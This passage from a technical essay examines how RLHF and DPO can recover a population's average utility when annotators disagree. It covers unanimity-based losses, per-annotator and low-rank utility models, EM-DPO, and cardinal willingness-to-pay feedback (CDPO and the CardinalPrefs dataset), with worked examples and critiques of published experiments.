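With only 160,800 labels, three types of annotator could each label the same 53,600 pairs once. All three would agree on at most 26,800 of those pairs, or on 13,400 if they were nearly indifferent on every pair. Ordinary training could instead use 160,800 different pairs with one label each. The experiment does not show which method would do better with that many labels.

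Another practical problem doesn't appear in the simulation, because redrawing gives every pair a label, however divisive the pair is. If real annotators judged each pair only once, the pairs left in the dataset would mostly be those on which the types already agree. In theory, this does no harm if the model can represent the target policy exactly. A more limited model would fit the uncontroversial comparisons best and be least accurate where people differ most.

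### Types of unequal size

The unanimity loss gives every type the same weight. In Population 1 of the running example, 60 percent of annotators prefer A by 1 and 40 percent prefer B by 1. With one label from each type, unanimous choices of A and B are equally common, so the method estimates no difference between the responses, although A's average advantage is 0.20. In Population 2, it estimates B's advantage as 1.44, but the true figure is 0.27.

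A developer can correct this by recruiting annotators in proportion to the size of each type. For Population 1, three labels from the majority and two from the minority give the right answer, but all five annotators agree in only 3.9 percent of cases. Matching Population 2's split of 74 and 26 percent exactly would take 50 annotators per comparison, and they would almost never all agree. Three labels from the majority and one from the minority come close to that split. B then has an advantage of 0.22, and all four annotators agree in 2.7 percent of cases.

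Reweighting the loss cannot replace the additional annotators. If two types make up 60 and 40 percent of the population and each provides one label, raising $\Delta_1$ by $0.4t$ and lowering $\Delta_2$ by $0.6t$ leaves the population average unchanged. But all four terms in the condition on the derivatives change at different rates, so all four derivatives must be zero. A reward model trained with any loss of the form covered by the theorem therefore cannot learn from any comparison, even a unanimous one. Training separate reward models avoids this problem because developers can weight the models' scores by population share.

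*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the views of demographic groups and combined them to predict a population's opinions. Weighting the groups equally worked better overall than weighting them by size, partly because predictions for groups with larger weights tended to be less accurate. This is a reason to check the estimates for large groups, but it does not change which weights define the target policy.

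### Assigning annotators to types

A developer might use a questionnaire to assign annotators to types, and some of the assignments will be wrong. Suppose that two equally large types prefer A by 1 and B by 3.886, so B's average advantage is 1.44. If 10 percent of the annotators assigned to each type belong to the other, minimizing the unanimity loss gives an estimate of only 0.82 for this advantage. If the assignment is random, the estimate is 0.51, the same as with ordinary DPO, because each label is then a draw from the pooled population.

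Types that are too broad bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. If half of a type prefers A by 6 and the other half prefers B by 2, the average preference for A is 2, but the type as a whole chooses A 56 percent of the time, which looks like a preference of 0.23. Splitting the type into narrower ones removes this error, but every additional type makes unanimity rarer.

Nationality is probably too broad to define a type of annotator. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they wanted chatbot responses to express. Their public dataset, Community Alignment, includes more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, which is fairly close to the design that the unanimity loss requires. Age may be a more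 useful division than political affiliation or ethnicity. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

Letting an algorithm find the types is not reliably better. Aouad and colleagues tried this with several answers from each annotator. Their method outperformed ordinary RLHF when it assumed two types, but its performance got worse with three or five, perhaps because each type then had too little data or because the algorithm converged on a poor solution.

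Demographic groups may also be poor types even when developers combine several characteristics. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict how 2,614 annotators had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education to the text improved the predictions somewhat, mainly for annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique and therefore identified them. It barely improved predictions for annotators the model had not seen in training. Using an identifier for each annotator instead of the demographic information improved predictions much more for annotators seen in training.

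## Estimating each annotator's utility function and averaging

A developer who knows which answers came from which annotator can model each annotator separately, and this opens an indirect route to the target policy. Shirali and colleagues suggest it as the practical alternative to discarding disagreements. It has four steps:

1. Fit a utility function $\hat u_i(x,y)$ to the choices of each annotator $i$, or of each annotator type.
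2. For every pair of responses in the training set, average the estimated utility differences over the population. The constant that choices leave undetermined for each annotator cancels out here.
3. Throw away the original label and draw a new one, so that A wins with probability $\sigma$ of the average difference.
4. Train a policy on the new labels with DPO.

The relabeled data look like the choices of one Bradley–Terry annotator whose utility function is the population average, and DPO is consistent for such an annotator. In Population 2 of the running example, the fitted utility differences would be 1 for 74 percent of annotators and −3.886 for the rest. Their average is −0.27, so A wins 43.3 percent of the new labels, compared with 54.6 percent of the original ones. With $\beta=0.2$, DPO then gives A a probability of 21 percent, as the target policy does.

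The new labels have to be either random or the probability that one response beats the other. If the developer always labeled the response with the higher average utility as the winner, B would always beat A, and DPO could keep lowering its loss by pushing A's probability toward zero. The policy would rank the responses correctly but wouldn't reflect how far apart their average utilities are.

This approach keeps all the data because each label improves the estimate for the annotator who gave it, whether or not anyone else agrees. No two annotators need to see the same pair of responses. But the developer has to train and store more models, and predict what each annotator would think of responses that annotator never saw.

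### How many answers one annotator has to give

Chidambaram and colleagues state a condition under which binary choices reveal one person's utility function. As in their analysis of three-way choices, utility is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If the annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$, the comparison gives one linear equation for the weights:

$$\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

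These equations have a unique solution if the matrix of feature differences has full rank, meaning that it has as many linearly independent rows as there are features (their Lemma 4.3). This requires at least as many comparisons as features, so 1,000 features need at least 1,000 comparisons. Ten comparisons between responses that differ only in length count as one. Unlike the method that recovers average utility from pooled choices under the same linear model, this method works with ordinary pairs of quite different responses.

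The lemma treats $p$ as known, but a single answer shows only which response the annotator chose. If an annotator answers ten independent comparisons once each, some set of ten weights always predicts every answer correctly, whatever the answers are. Doubling those weights makes the answers more likely under the model, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

Liu, Shi and Sun's formula for the information in one answer gives a more realistic count of the answers needed. The information is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ times the outer product of the vector of feature differences with itself, where $z$ is the utility difference. The first factor is at most one quarter, its value when the annotator is indifferent. With $n$ answers and $d$ features, the squared standard error of an estimated utility difference, averaged over the comparisons in the data, is therefore at least about $4d/n$. A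 standard error of 0.5, which is still coarse, takes at least 16 answers per feature.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed if choice probabilities are known exactly | 10 | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| Single answers needed for a standard error of 0.5 | 160 | 16,000 | 65,536 |

The last column is for 4,096 features because Mistral 7B computes that many for a text. The largest version of GPT-3 computes 12,288. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that for realistic reward models, the number of answers per person would have to grow without limit as the models get richer.

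Averaging over many annotators relaxes this requirement somewhat, because random errors in their estimates cancel, but systematic errors remain. Suppose that everyone in Population 2 compares A with B ten times, with independent errors, and that the developer estimates each person's log-odds after adding half a choice to each side, a common way to avoid infinite estimates. The minority's estimated preference for B then averages 2.8 instead of 3.9, because most of these annotators pick B all ten times and the developer can't tell from their answers how strongly they prefer it. The estimated population average is +0.01, or −0.12 with 20 answers each, whereas the true value is −0.27. Recruiting more annotators would not change either estimate.

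### Datasets that record who answered

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes PRISM, the best-known public dataset of this kind, which was collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. A pseudonymous identifier links each answer to the participant's profile, which records age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. The profile also includes the participant's description of their values, the instructions they would give an AI system, and ratings of how much they care about qualities such as factuality and creativity.

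Participants then held up to six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. They scored up to four responses to each opening prompt and two at each later turn, which produced 68,371 scored responses from 21 language models. Turning the scores into pairwise choices gives roughly 50 pairs per participant. By the count above, that is enough for about three features, but the true number is lower because pairs that share a response are not independent.

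PRISM also shows why it is hard to fill in the utilities that an annotator never revealed. Participants wrote their own prompts, and what they asked about depended partly on who they were. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The target policy needs everyone's utility for every prompt, so a developer would have to guess what people think of answers to questions they would not ask.

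Other datasets trade off the number of people against the number of answers from each person. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) used several of them. The figures below are for the versions used in that paper, which for PRISM kept about one comparison per conversation.

| Dataset | What people judged | People | Answers per person | Background attributes |
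|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions | 10,000 | 73 | 11 |
| Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 43 | 18 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | about 400 | 5 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political opinions | 259 | 12 | 9 |
| PRISM | Chatbot responses | 1,400 | 6 | 20 |

A dataset of summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI released with annotator identifiers has far more answers per person. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) uses the ten annotators with the most answers, which gives 23,292 comparisons for training, over 2,300 per person. But ten people are too few to estimate a population's average utility well. Even if we knew the exact utilities of ten random members of Population 2, the standard error of their average would be 0.68, more than twice the size of the true average. With 1,500 people it would be 0.06.

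Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 10 to 100 participants from their data, picked the language model with the highest mean rating in each group, and checked how the wider US or UK sample rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model with a lower mean rating in the full sample. Groups drawn from a single demographic, such as men, tended to pick models that served everybody else less well.

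Estimating the average utility function requires many people, and estimating each person's utility function requires many answers from that person. Researchers have tried several ways to use fewer answers per person, each of which replaces the missing data with an assumption.

### A small set of shared concerns

Annotators may differ only in how much weight they give to a few things that everybody's judgment draws on. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write this as

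$$u_i(x,y)=\theta_i^\top\,\psi\big(\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\psi$ condenses the $d$ features of a response into a much smaller number $k$. All annotators share $\psi$, and only the $k$ weights in $\theta_i$ belong to annotator $i$. The developer fits everything together by maximum likelihood. For a new annotator, $\psi$ stays fixed and only the weights remain to be learned.

With 1,500 annotators and 4,096 features, separate utility functions would have about 6.1 million unknown weights. If $\psi$ is linear and $k=10$, there are about 56,000, of which each annotator's own answers have to determine only ten. For $N$ annotators who give $n$ answers each, the guarantee that Park and colleagues prove for a linear $\psi$ works out, apart from constants and logarithms, to a loss in utility of at most

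$$\sqrt{\frac{k^2d}{Nn}+\frac{k^2}{n}}.$$

The first term is the error from learning $\psi$, and it vanishes as the number of annotators grows. The second depends only on how many questions each annotator answers. The constants grow exponentially with the strength of the strongest preferences, because answers on the flat part of the choice curve provide little information. Park and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a policy trained on the average of the estimated utilities, which also includes a term that adding annotators cannot reduce.

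They rely mainly on two assumptions: every annotator's utility lies in the shared $k$-dimensional space, and the annotators' weights spread over all $k$ directions, so that each direction matters to many people. If few annotators resemble the low-income students who depend on information about the Pell Grant, a fit with small $k$ may use its directions for length and tone and leave out financial aid. The low-income annotators would then appear nearly indifferent, and the average would omit the strong minority preference that should have changed it. A developer could detect this by holding out some of each annotator's answers and checking how well the model predicts them. For people whose concerns the model lacks, these predictions stop improving however many other answers they give.

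Several later methods use the same equation. In *LoRe* (2025), each annotator's weights on the basis functions are positive and sum to one, so no annotator's modeled preference between two responses can be stronger than that of the most extreme basis function. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes the data as a mostly empty table with one row per person and one column per pair of responses, where the underlying utility differences form a low-rank matrix. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes both for estimating each person's weights separately and without a measure of uncertainty. That criticism matters when people give six answers each. Using the typical pattern of weights across people makes such estimates steadier, but it also pulls the estimates for unusual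 annotators toward everyone else's.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what annotators share from how they differ and analyzes each part on its own. This could help a developer see what the shared directions represent and which concerns are missing.

### A learned code for each annotator

Li and colleagues do not assume that utility is linear in anything. Their reward model reads an extra input $e_i$, a list of numbers that stands for the annotator and that training adjusts along with the rest of the network:

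$$u_i(x,y)=r(x,y,e_i),\qquad e_i=e_0+o_i.$$

The part $e_0$ is common to everybody and $o_i$ is the annotator's own offset. In another version, $e_i$ is a weighted mix of a few shared codes. The input can also be a profile or a person's past writing, though the experiments used only identifiers. The loss for one choice by annotator $i$ mixes a personal term with a generic one:

$$-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,e_i)-r(y_l,e_i)\big)-(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,e_0)-r(y_l,e_0)\big).$$

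This method makes up for the missing data by assuming that a network can learn from other annotators how a small offset should change a judgment. The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on choices by the ten annotators of Reddit summaries. They then tested how often it scored the chosen summary higher, both for new choices by these ten and for choices by annotators absent from the training data. They gave all the absent annotators the generic code.

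| | Ten known annotators | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Personal codes, $\lambda=1$ | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Personal codes, $\lambda=0.5$ | 61.72% | 60.65% |

Li and colleagues take the best row as evidence that the model adapts to individuals. But accuracy rose by 1.45 points for both known and unseen annotators, and the model had no information about the unseen ones. In the DPO version of the experiment, the gain was slightly larger for unseen annotators (0.98 points) than for known ones (0.85). If personal codes had captured personal taste, the known annotators should have gained more. They did not, despite giving more than 2,000 answers each. This suggests that either these ten people judged summaries in much the same way or the offsets didn't capture their differences.

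A developer who wants average utility should score each response with each annotator's code and average the scores, rather than treat the generic code as an average person. The generic code's term in the loss fits one score to everybody's pooled choices, so using it has the same problems as ordinary training, including Borda count.

### Profiles in place of answers

A profile could remove the need for personal answers altogether. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a model of this kind, in which

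$$u_i(x,y)=v_i^\top\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y).$$

The vector $v_i$ lists what the developer knows about annotator $i$, for instance from a questionnaire, and the low-rank matrix $\Theta$ converts those facts into weights on the features of a response. If $v_i$ records only the annotator's group, the model reduces to one utility function per group.

The assumption is that people with the same profile want the same things. This is easy to test. If a person's earlier choices still improve predictions of their later ones once the profile is known, the profile is missing information about what that person wants.

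Sorensen and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a language model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict how people would rate new items. They gave it either no information about the person, all of the person's demographic attributes, some of their past ratings, or a "value profile", a short text about the person's values that another model had written from those ratings. They measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error for people who were not in the training data.

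Past ratings helped most on all four larger datasets, and value profiles kept over 70 percent of that benefit. Demographics made a small and generally insignificant difference, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts answers to political questions well. Combining demographics with a value profile usually worked best, so demographics add a little even when a summary of the person's choices is available. The results for PRISM, the only dataset tested that consists of choices between chatbot responses, were too noisy for firm comparisons.

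This agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found when they compared identifiers with demographics. *ExpertIVS* (2026) reached a similar result when it used language models to simulate respondents to the World Values Survey. The models were given written accounts of each respondent's values, and adding demographics to those accounts was largely redundant. The models were also poor at inferring demographics from values, with an average accuracy of 39.5 percent for Kenyan respondents and 59.2 percent for British ones.

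Such tests measure only how well a particular model uses a profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models predict individual preferences, found that the benefit of adding a user profile depended on the model, and that larger models were not reliably better. If adding a profile shows no benefit, this may therefore be partly due to a weakness of the model.

What people say in questionnaires about what they want from an AI system may not match what influences their choices. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were to them, and after each conversation they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, perhaps because the conversations and models varied so much. Nearly everyone initially rated factuality, fluency and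 helpfulness as important, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100, so those ratings do little to distinguish people. Opinions on whether an AI system should reflect the user's own values varied much more.

### Letting the choices define the types

Annotators' answers predict their other answers better than their demographics do, so it makes sense to group annotators by how they answer. Sorensen and colleagues did this by assigning each person to whichever of a few value profiles best predicted their ratings. On DICES and OpinionQA, two groups kept 60 and 51 percent of the usable information about individuals, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Grouping was much less effective on hate speech and moral judgments, though it still kept at least 20 percent. A few groups may therefore describe some kinds of disagreement well and others badly.

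EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues that trains one policy per type, assumes that annotator $i$ has one of $K$ utility functions, $u_i=u_{z_i}$, where the type $z_i$ is unknown. Starting from a rough grouping, it alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given the current policies:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}.$$

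Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$ in the population, $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$th choice, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability of that choice under the policy for type $k$, calculated as in DPO. The maximization step updates the shares and the policies:

$$\eta_k\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_{ik},\qquad \pi_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log P_\pi(c_{ij}).$$

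The second update is ordinary DPO for each type, with each annotator's choices weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

Suppose the algorithm has already found the two types in Population 2. A new annotator who picks B once has a 56 percent probability of belonging to the minority. After two independent choices of B the probability is 82 percent, and after three it is 94 percent. The method saves data because a few answers can identify someone's type even when they are too few to estimate a whole utility function. Park and colleagues analyze a variant that assigns each annotator firmly to one cluster. Their guarantee for it improves more slowly than the one for shared concerns, and halving the error can take 16 times as many answers per person instead of four.

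Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country. They simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), each answering 32 questions. For each question, they sampled the annotator's answer from the poll results for that annotator's country and marked a random other option as rejected. They did not give the algorithm the annotators' countries. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each country.

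| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO with true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by population share, its average accuracy was 74.2 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for DPO. Even knowing the annotators' true countries helped little, so annotators from the four countries probably agreed on most questions, in which case no method of finding types could improve accuracy much.

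The setup also favors the method's main assumption. A simulated annotator draws every answer from the national distribution, so Mexicans differ from one another only by chance, and each country's annotators really do form a single type. Real preferences probably vary continuously, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the algorithm is sensitive to its starting point. If the assumption is wrong, the groups are likely to change when the developer reruns the algorithm from a different starting point, and adding types will keep improving predictions, with no obvious number at which to stop.

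To obtain the target policy from these policies, a developer would average their log-ratios $\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with the shares $\eta_k$ as weights. Picking one of the policies at random for each response is not equivalent, because that averages probabilities instead of utilities. When Chidambaram and colleagues tried random picking as a baseline, the worst-served group's regret was 3.54, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. With their own method of combining the policies, which minimizes the largest regret, it was 1.73. They did not test averaging utilities.

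That average depends on the sizes of the estimated utility differences as well as their signs, and the sizes in this experiment look doubtful. EM-DPO's margins between chosen and rejected answers were wider than those of the policies trained with true countries, by 13 percent for Indonesia and 37 percent for Pakistan. Overconfidence is a likelier explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the algorithm found structure hidden within the country labels, because all simulated people from the same country draw from the same distribution. Reporting whichever policy had the widest margin on each country's test data probably contributed too. Inflated margins hardly affect accuracy, but a type whose margins are inflated by 37 percent counts for more in an average than its share of the population.

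## Asking annotators how much better one response is

Utility functions fitted to choices are least reliable about the size of strong preferences, which greatly affects average utility. A developer can instead ask annotators how much better one response is than another. With this cardinal feedback, one answer from each anonymous annotator can identify average utility without annotator types or an exact model of people's errors.

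### Questions whose answers are linear in utility

Pooled choices hide average utility because the probability of choosing A is a curved function of the utility difference. Gölz and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the probability of some answer were linear in utility. The idea comes from *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010), which studies cooperating machines that can exchange little information. Its example is a team of Mars rovers choosing among a million plans. A rover would need about 20 million bits to report its utility for every plan, but only 20 bits to vote for one.

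If each rover votes for its favorite plan, the winner can be far worse than the best plan. Caragiannis and Procaccia therefore have each rover vote at random, choosing each plan with probability equal to its utility for that rover. They assume each rover's utilities are never negative and add up to 1. A plan's expected number of votes then equals its total utility across rovers, so with enough rovers the winner is almost as good as the best plan.

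People will not roll dice before they answer, but the developer can put the dice into the question. Suppose nobody prefers A to B, or B to A, by more than $c$ units of utility. For each annotator, the developer draws a threshold $t$ uniformly between $-c$ and $c$ and asks whether the utility of A minus that of B is greater than $t$. An annotator whose difference is $\Delta$ says yes whenever $t$ falls below $\Delta$, which happens with probability

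$$\frac{\Delta+c}{2c}=\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{2c}.$$

Averaging over annotators only replaces $\Delta$ with its average $\bar\Delta$. In the running example, with thresholds from −5 to 5, $0.5+0.20/10=52$ percent of Population 1 and $0.5-0.27/10=47.3$ percent of Population 2 say "yes". A therefore correctly comes out ahead in Population 1 and behind in Population 2.

About 1,400 answers are enough to put Population 2's share two standard errors below 50 percent. Comparing very similar responses required several times as many answers and worked only if utility was linear in known features.

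Random errors in an annotator's impression of $\Delta$ don't change the probability of a yes, whatever their distribution, as long as they average zero and the impression stays within the range of thresholds. Bradley–Terry errors would sometimes push the minority's impression in Population 2 below −5, the lowest threshold, making the estimate −0.21 instead of −0.27. Thresholds from −10 to 10 would remove nearly all of this bias but require four times as many answers for the same precision.

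Whatever range of thresholds the developer chooses, some populations will include people whose preferences fall outside it. With thresholds from −5 to 5, a person who prefers A by 1,000 counts as preferring it by 5. The impossibility proofs use tiny minorities with enormous preferences, and these minorities would still mislead the developer.

### Random prices and lotteries

Hardly anyone could say whether A is better than B by more than 2.3 units of utility, so the threshold has to be expressed in something familiar, such as money. The developer can ask whether the annotator would rather have A, or B plus $t$ dollars, where a negative $t$ means that the annotator pays. If an extra dollar always adds the same amount of utility, the annotator picks A exactly when the utility difference, measured in dollars, exceeds $t$. If the developer then carries out the choice, an annotator who cares only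 about this outcome has no reason to lie, because they cannot influence $t$ and a dishonest answer can only get them the option they like less.

Economists have long used random prices in this way. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, reported an experiment to measure utility, which they considered almost impossible to measure directly. In the procedure now named after them, a buyer bids the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If that price is below the bid, the buyer gets the item at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. The buyer does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

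A bid carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. If annotators stated their utility differences exactly, about 250 of them would be enough to place Population 2's average two standard errors below zero, compared with 1,400 yes-or-no answers. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) study the general trade-off between the number of bits each voter reports and the distortion of the result. They jointly design the question and the rule for combining answers.

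The threshold can also be a probability. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, proposed inferring utility from choices that involve risk, because earlier attempts based on prices and household budgets had failed. For language models, take a response G that every annotator considers excellent and a response H that every annotator considers useless, such as an empty reply. The developer draws a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and offers a choice between A for certain and a lottery that gives G with probability $p$ and H otherwise. An annotator who maximizes expected utility takes A when $u(A)>p\,u(G)+(1-p)\,u(H)$. If A lies between H and G, this happens with probability

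$$\frac{u(A)-u(H)}{u(G)-u(H)},$$

which is linear in $u(A)$. Asking other annotators the same question about B and subtracting the two shares gives the average difference between A and B, with each annotator's own gap between G and H as the unit.

The developer can run the lottery without money by showing the annotator whichever response the draw selects. But the method relies on annotators weighing a 70 percent chance as 70 percent and caring which response they get. Someone paid to judge answers to other people's questions may not care.

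### Willingness to pay for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask annotators to put a price on how much better one response is. Their argument concerns one developer's trade-offs across prompts rather than disagreement between people. Suppose one model removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, while another slightly improves the wording of two other answers. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, even if the developer cares far more about the medical error.

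Their impossibility theorem is that no algorithm given only which response is better on each prompt can always find the model that the developer likes best. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1, and the second is better on prompt 2. A developer who cares more about prompt 1 and a developer who cares more about prompt 2 would label every pair of responses in the same way, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Siththaranjan and colleagues made much the same argument about annotators who never err, with two groups of annotators in place of the two prompts.

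Ordinary training makes such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the total loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem assumes that labels contain no errors. If labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, one developer's repeated choices would reveal the utility differences on every prompt and so determine the trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets rarely contain the same comparison twice. They also doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Almost everyone would pick a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and about as many would pick accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, even though the medical choice matters much more.

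That second reply amounts to rejecting the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies equally to methods that infer strength of preference from the choices of several annotators. If people judge spelling consistently because errors are easy to see, their consistency reflects how visible the difference is, not how much they care about it.

They instruct labelers to rank two responses and then enter the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. A rating from one to five would not serve the same purpose, because a five-star response is not five times as good as a one-star response, whereas five dollars are worth five times as much as one.

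Let $w$ be the amount that an annotator would pay to get $y'$ instead of $y$. In place of the usual loss, Whitfill and Slocum train the reward model to minimize

$$\sum\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

They call the equivalent for direct training cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). It replaces the difference in scores with $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios:

$$\sum\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\Big)^2.$$

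They prove that, with payments for every pair of responses, maximizing the fitted reward produces the model the developer likes best. The proof requires utility to be quasi-linear in money, meaning each extra dollar adds the same utility no matter how much money a person already has.

The loss also suits a divided population, although the paper does not analyze one. The mean minimizes the sum of squared errors, so the fitted difference approaches the average utility difference if the payments come from many anonymous annotators and equal their utility differences plus errors that average zero. That average is +0.20 in Population 1 and −0.27 in Population 2, and CDPO would then converge on the target policy. Minimizing absolute errors would not work, because it would give the median, which is +1 in both populations.

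Training on payments would also stop the learned ranking from depending on which responses the dataset contains. The average difference between K and M always equals the average difference between K and L plus the average difference between L and M, so a single set of scores can fit every comparison exactly. In the earlier example with those three responses, ordinary DPO changed its ranking when M became more common, but a sufficiently flexible model trained on average payments would rank L first in both cases.

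### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments and published them as a dataset called CardinalPrefs. The prompts and responses come from HH-RLHF and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. In the dataset, some labelers valued improvements in dollars, while others valued them relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1.

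The prices look sensible in two randomly chosen examples, one with a high price and one with a low price. A labeler's rescaled price for a proper list of common data structures was 6.34 when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message. The rescaled price for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was only 0.13 when the alternative was also accurate.

To check whether the payments contain information that choices lack, the researchers trained one model with CDPO and another with DPO, then compared the implied utility differences with payments that neither model had seen. The mean squared error was 56 percent lower for CDPO. They argue that the two errors would have been similar if the payments were only noise. But only CDPO learns the scale of the payments during training, so a model that had learned nothing except the typical size of a payment might also have beaten DPO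 on this measure. Multiplying DPO's scores by the best single constant before the comparison would have made the test fairer.

They also point out that the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence because the model describes the noise in a choice between two given responses, while the spread of payments across thousands of different pairs depends largely on which pairs the dataset contains.

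Their most direct test asked labelers which of two artificial models was better overall, a question they could answer because the models differed on only three prompts. Labelers also chose the better response to each prompt and stated their willingness to pay for it. Training then adjusted a single number, the relative weight of the two models in a blend. As a result, DPO in effect favors whichever model has the better response to two of the three prompts, while CDPO can favor a model whose response is much better on just one.

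CDPO put more weight on the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Only CDPO was right in 32 of these, and only DPO was right in 4. In the other 12, the labeler liked both models equally, so either answer counted as right.

This is good evidence that people can state preference strengths that match their own overall judgments. The study may overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one that gave promising results. It also tests only whether people can weigh one prompt against another, which is what the impossibility theorem is about. It did not require weighing one person's payments against another's.

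In a second experiment, a reward model replaced people, and its scores defined the true utilities. CDPO learned from the exact differences between scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat and reasoning prompts. CDPO achieved 50 percent higher average utility than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. Most of the advantage came from pairs with large differences. Real payments contain errors that these simulated ones did not, so the experiment shows the most that information about preference strength could help.

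Training the same model on the payments in CardinalPrefs gave much smaller gains:

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the response that the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
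| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. The results fit the theory, since CDPO was less accurate than DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But random guessing would score 50 percent in the first row, so neither model had learned much about which response the labelers preferred. The results also varied greatly with the penalty weight $\beta$. In the first row, DPO scored 50 percent and CDPO 65 percent at $\beta=0.01$, but both scored 34 percent at $\beta=0.25$.

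Arena-Hard is a benchmark that scores a model by how often its answers beat those of GPT-4. CDPO's answers won 55 percent more often than DPO's, but both lost more than nine times out of ten. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this experiment. The models differed by at most 0.4 points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. CDPO's advantage with real payments is therefore plausible but much less certain than its advantage in the experiment with three prompts.

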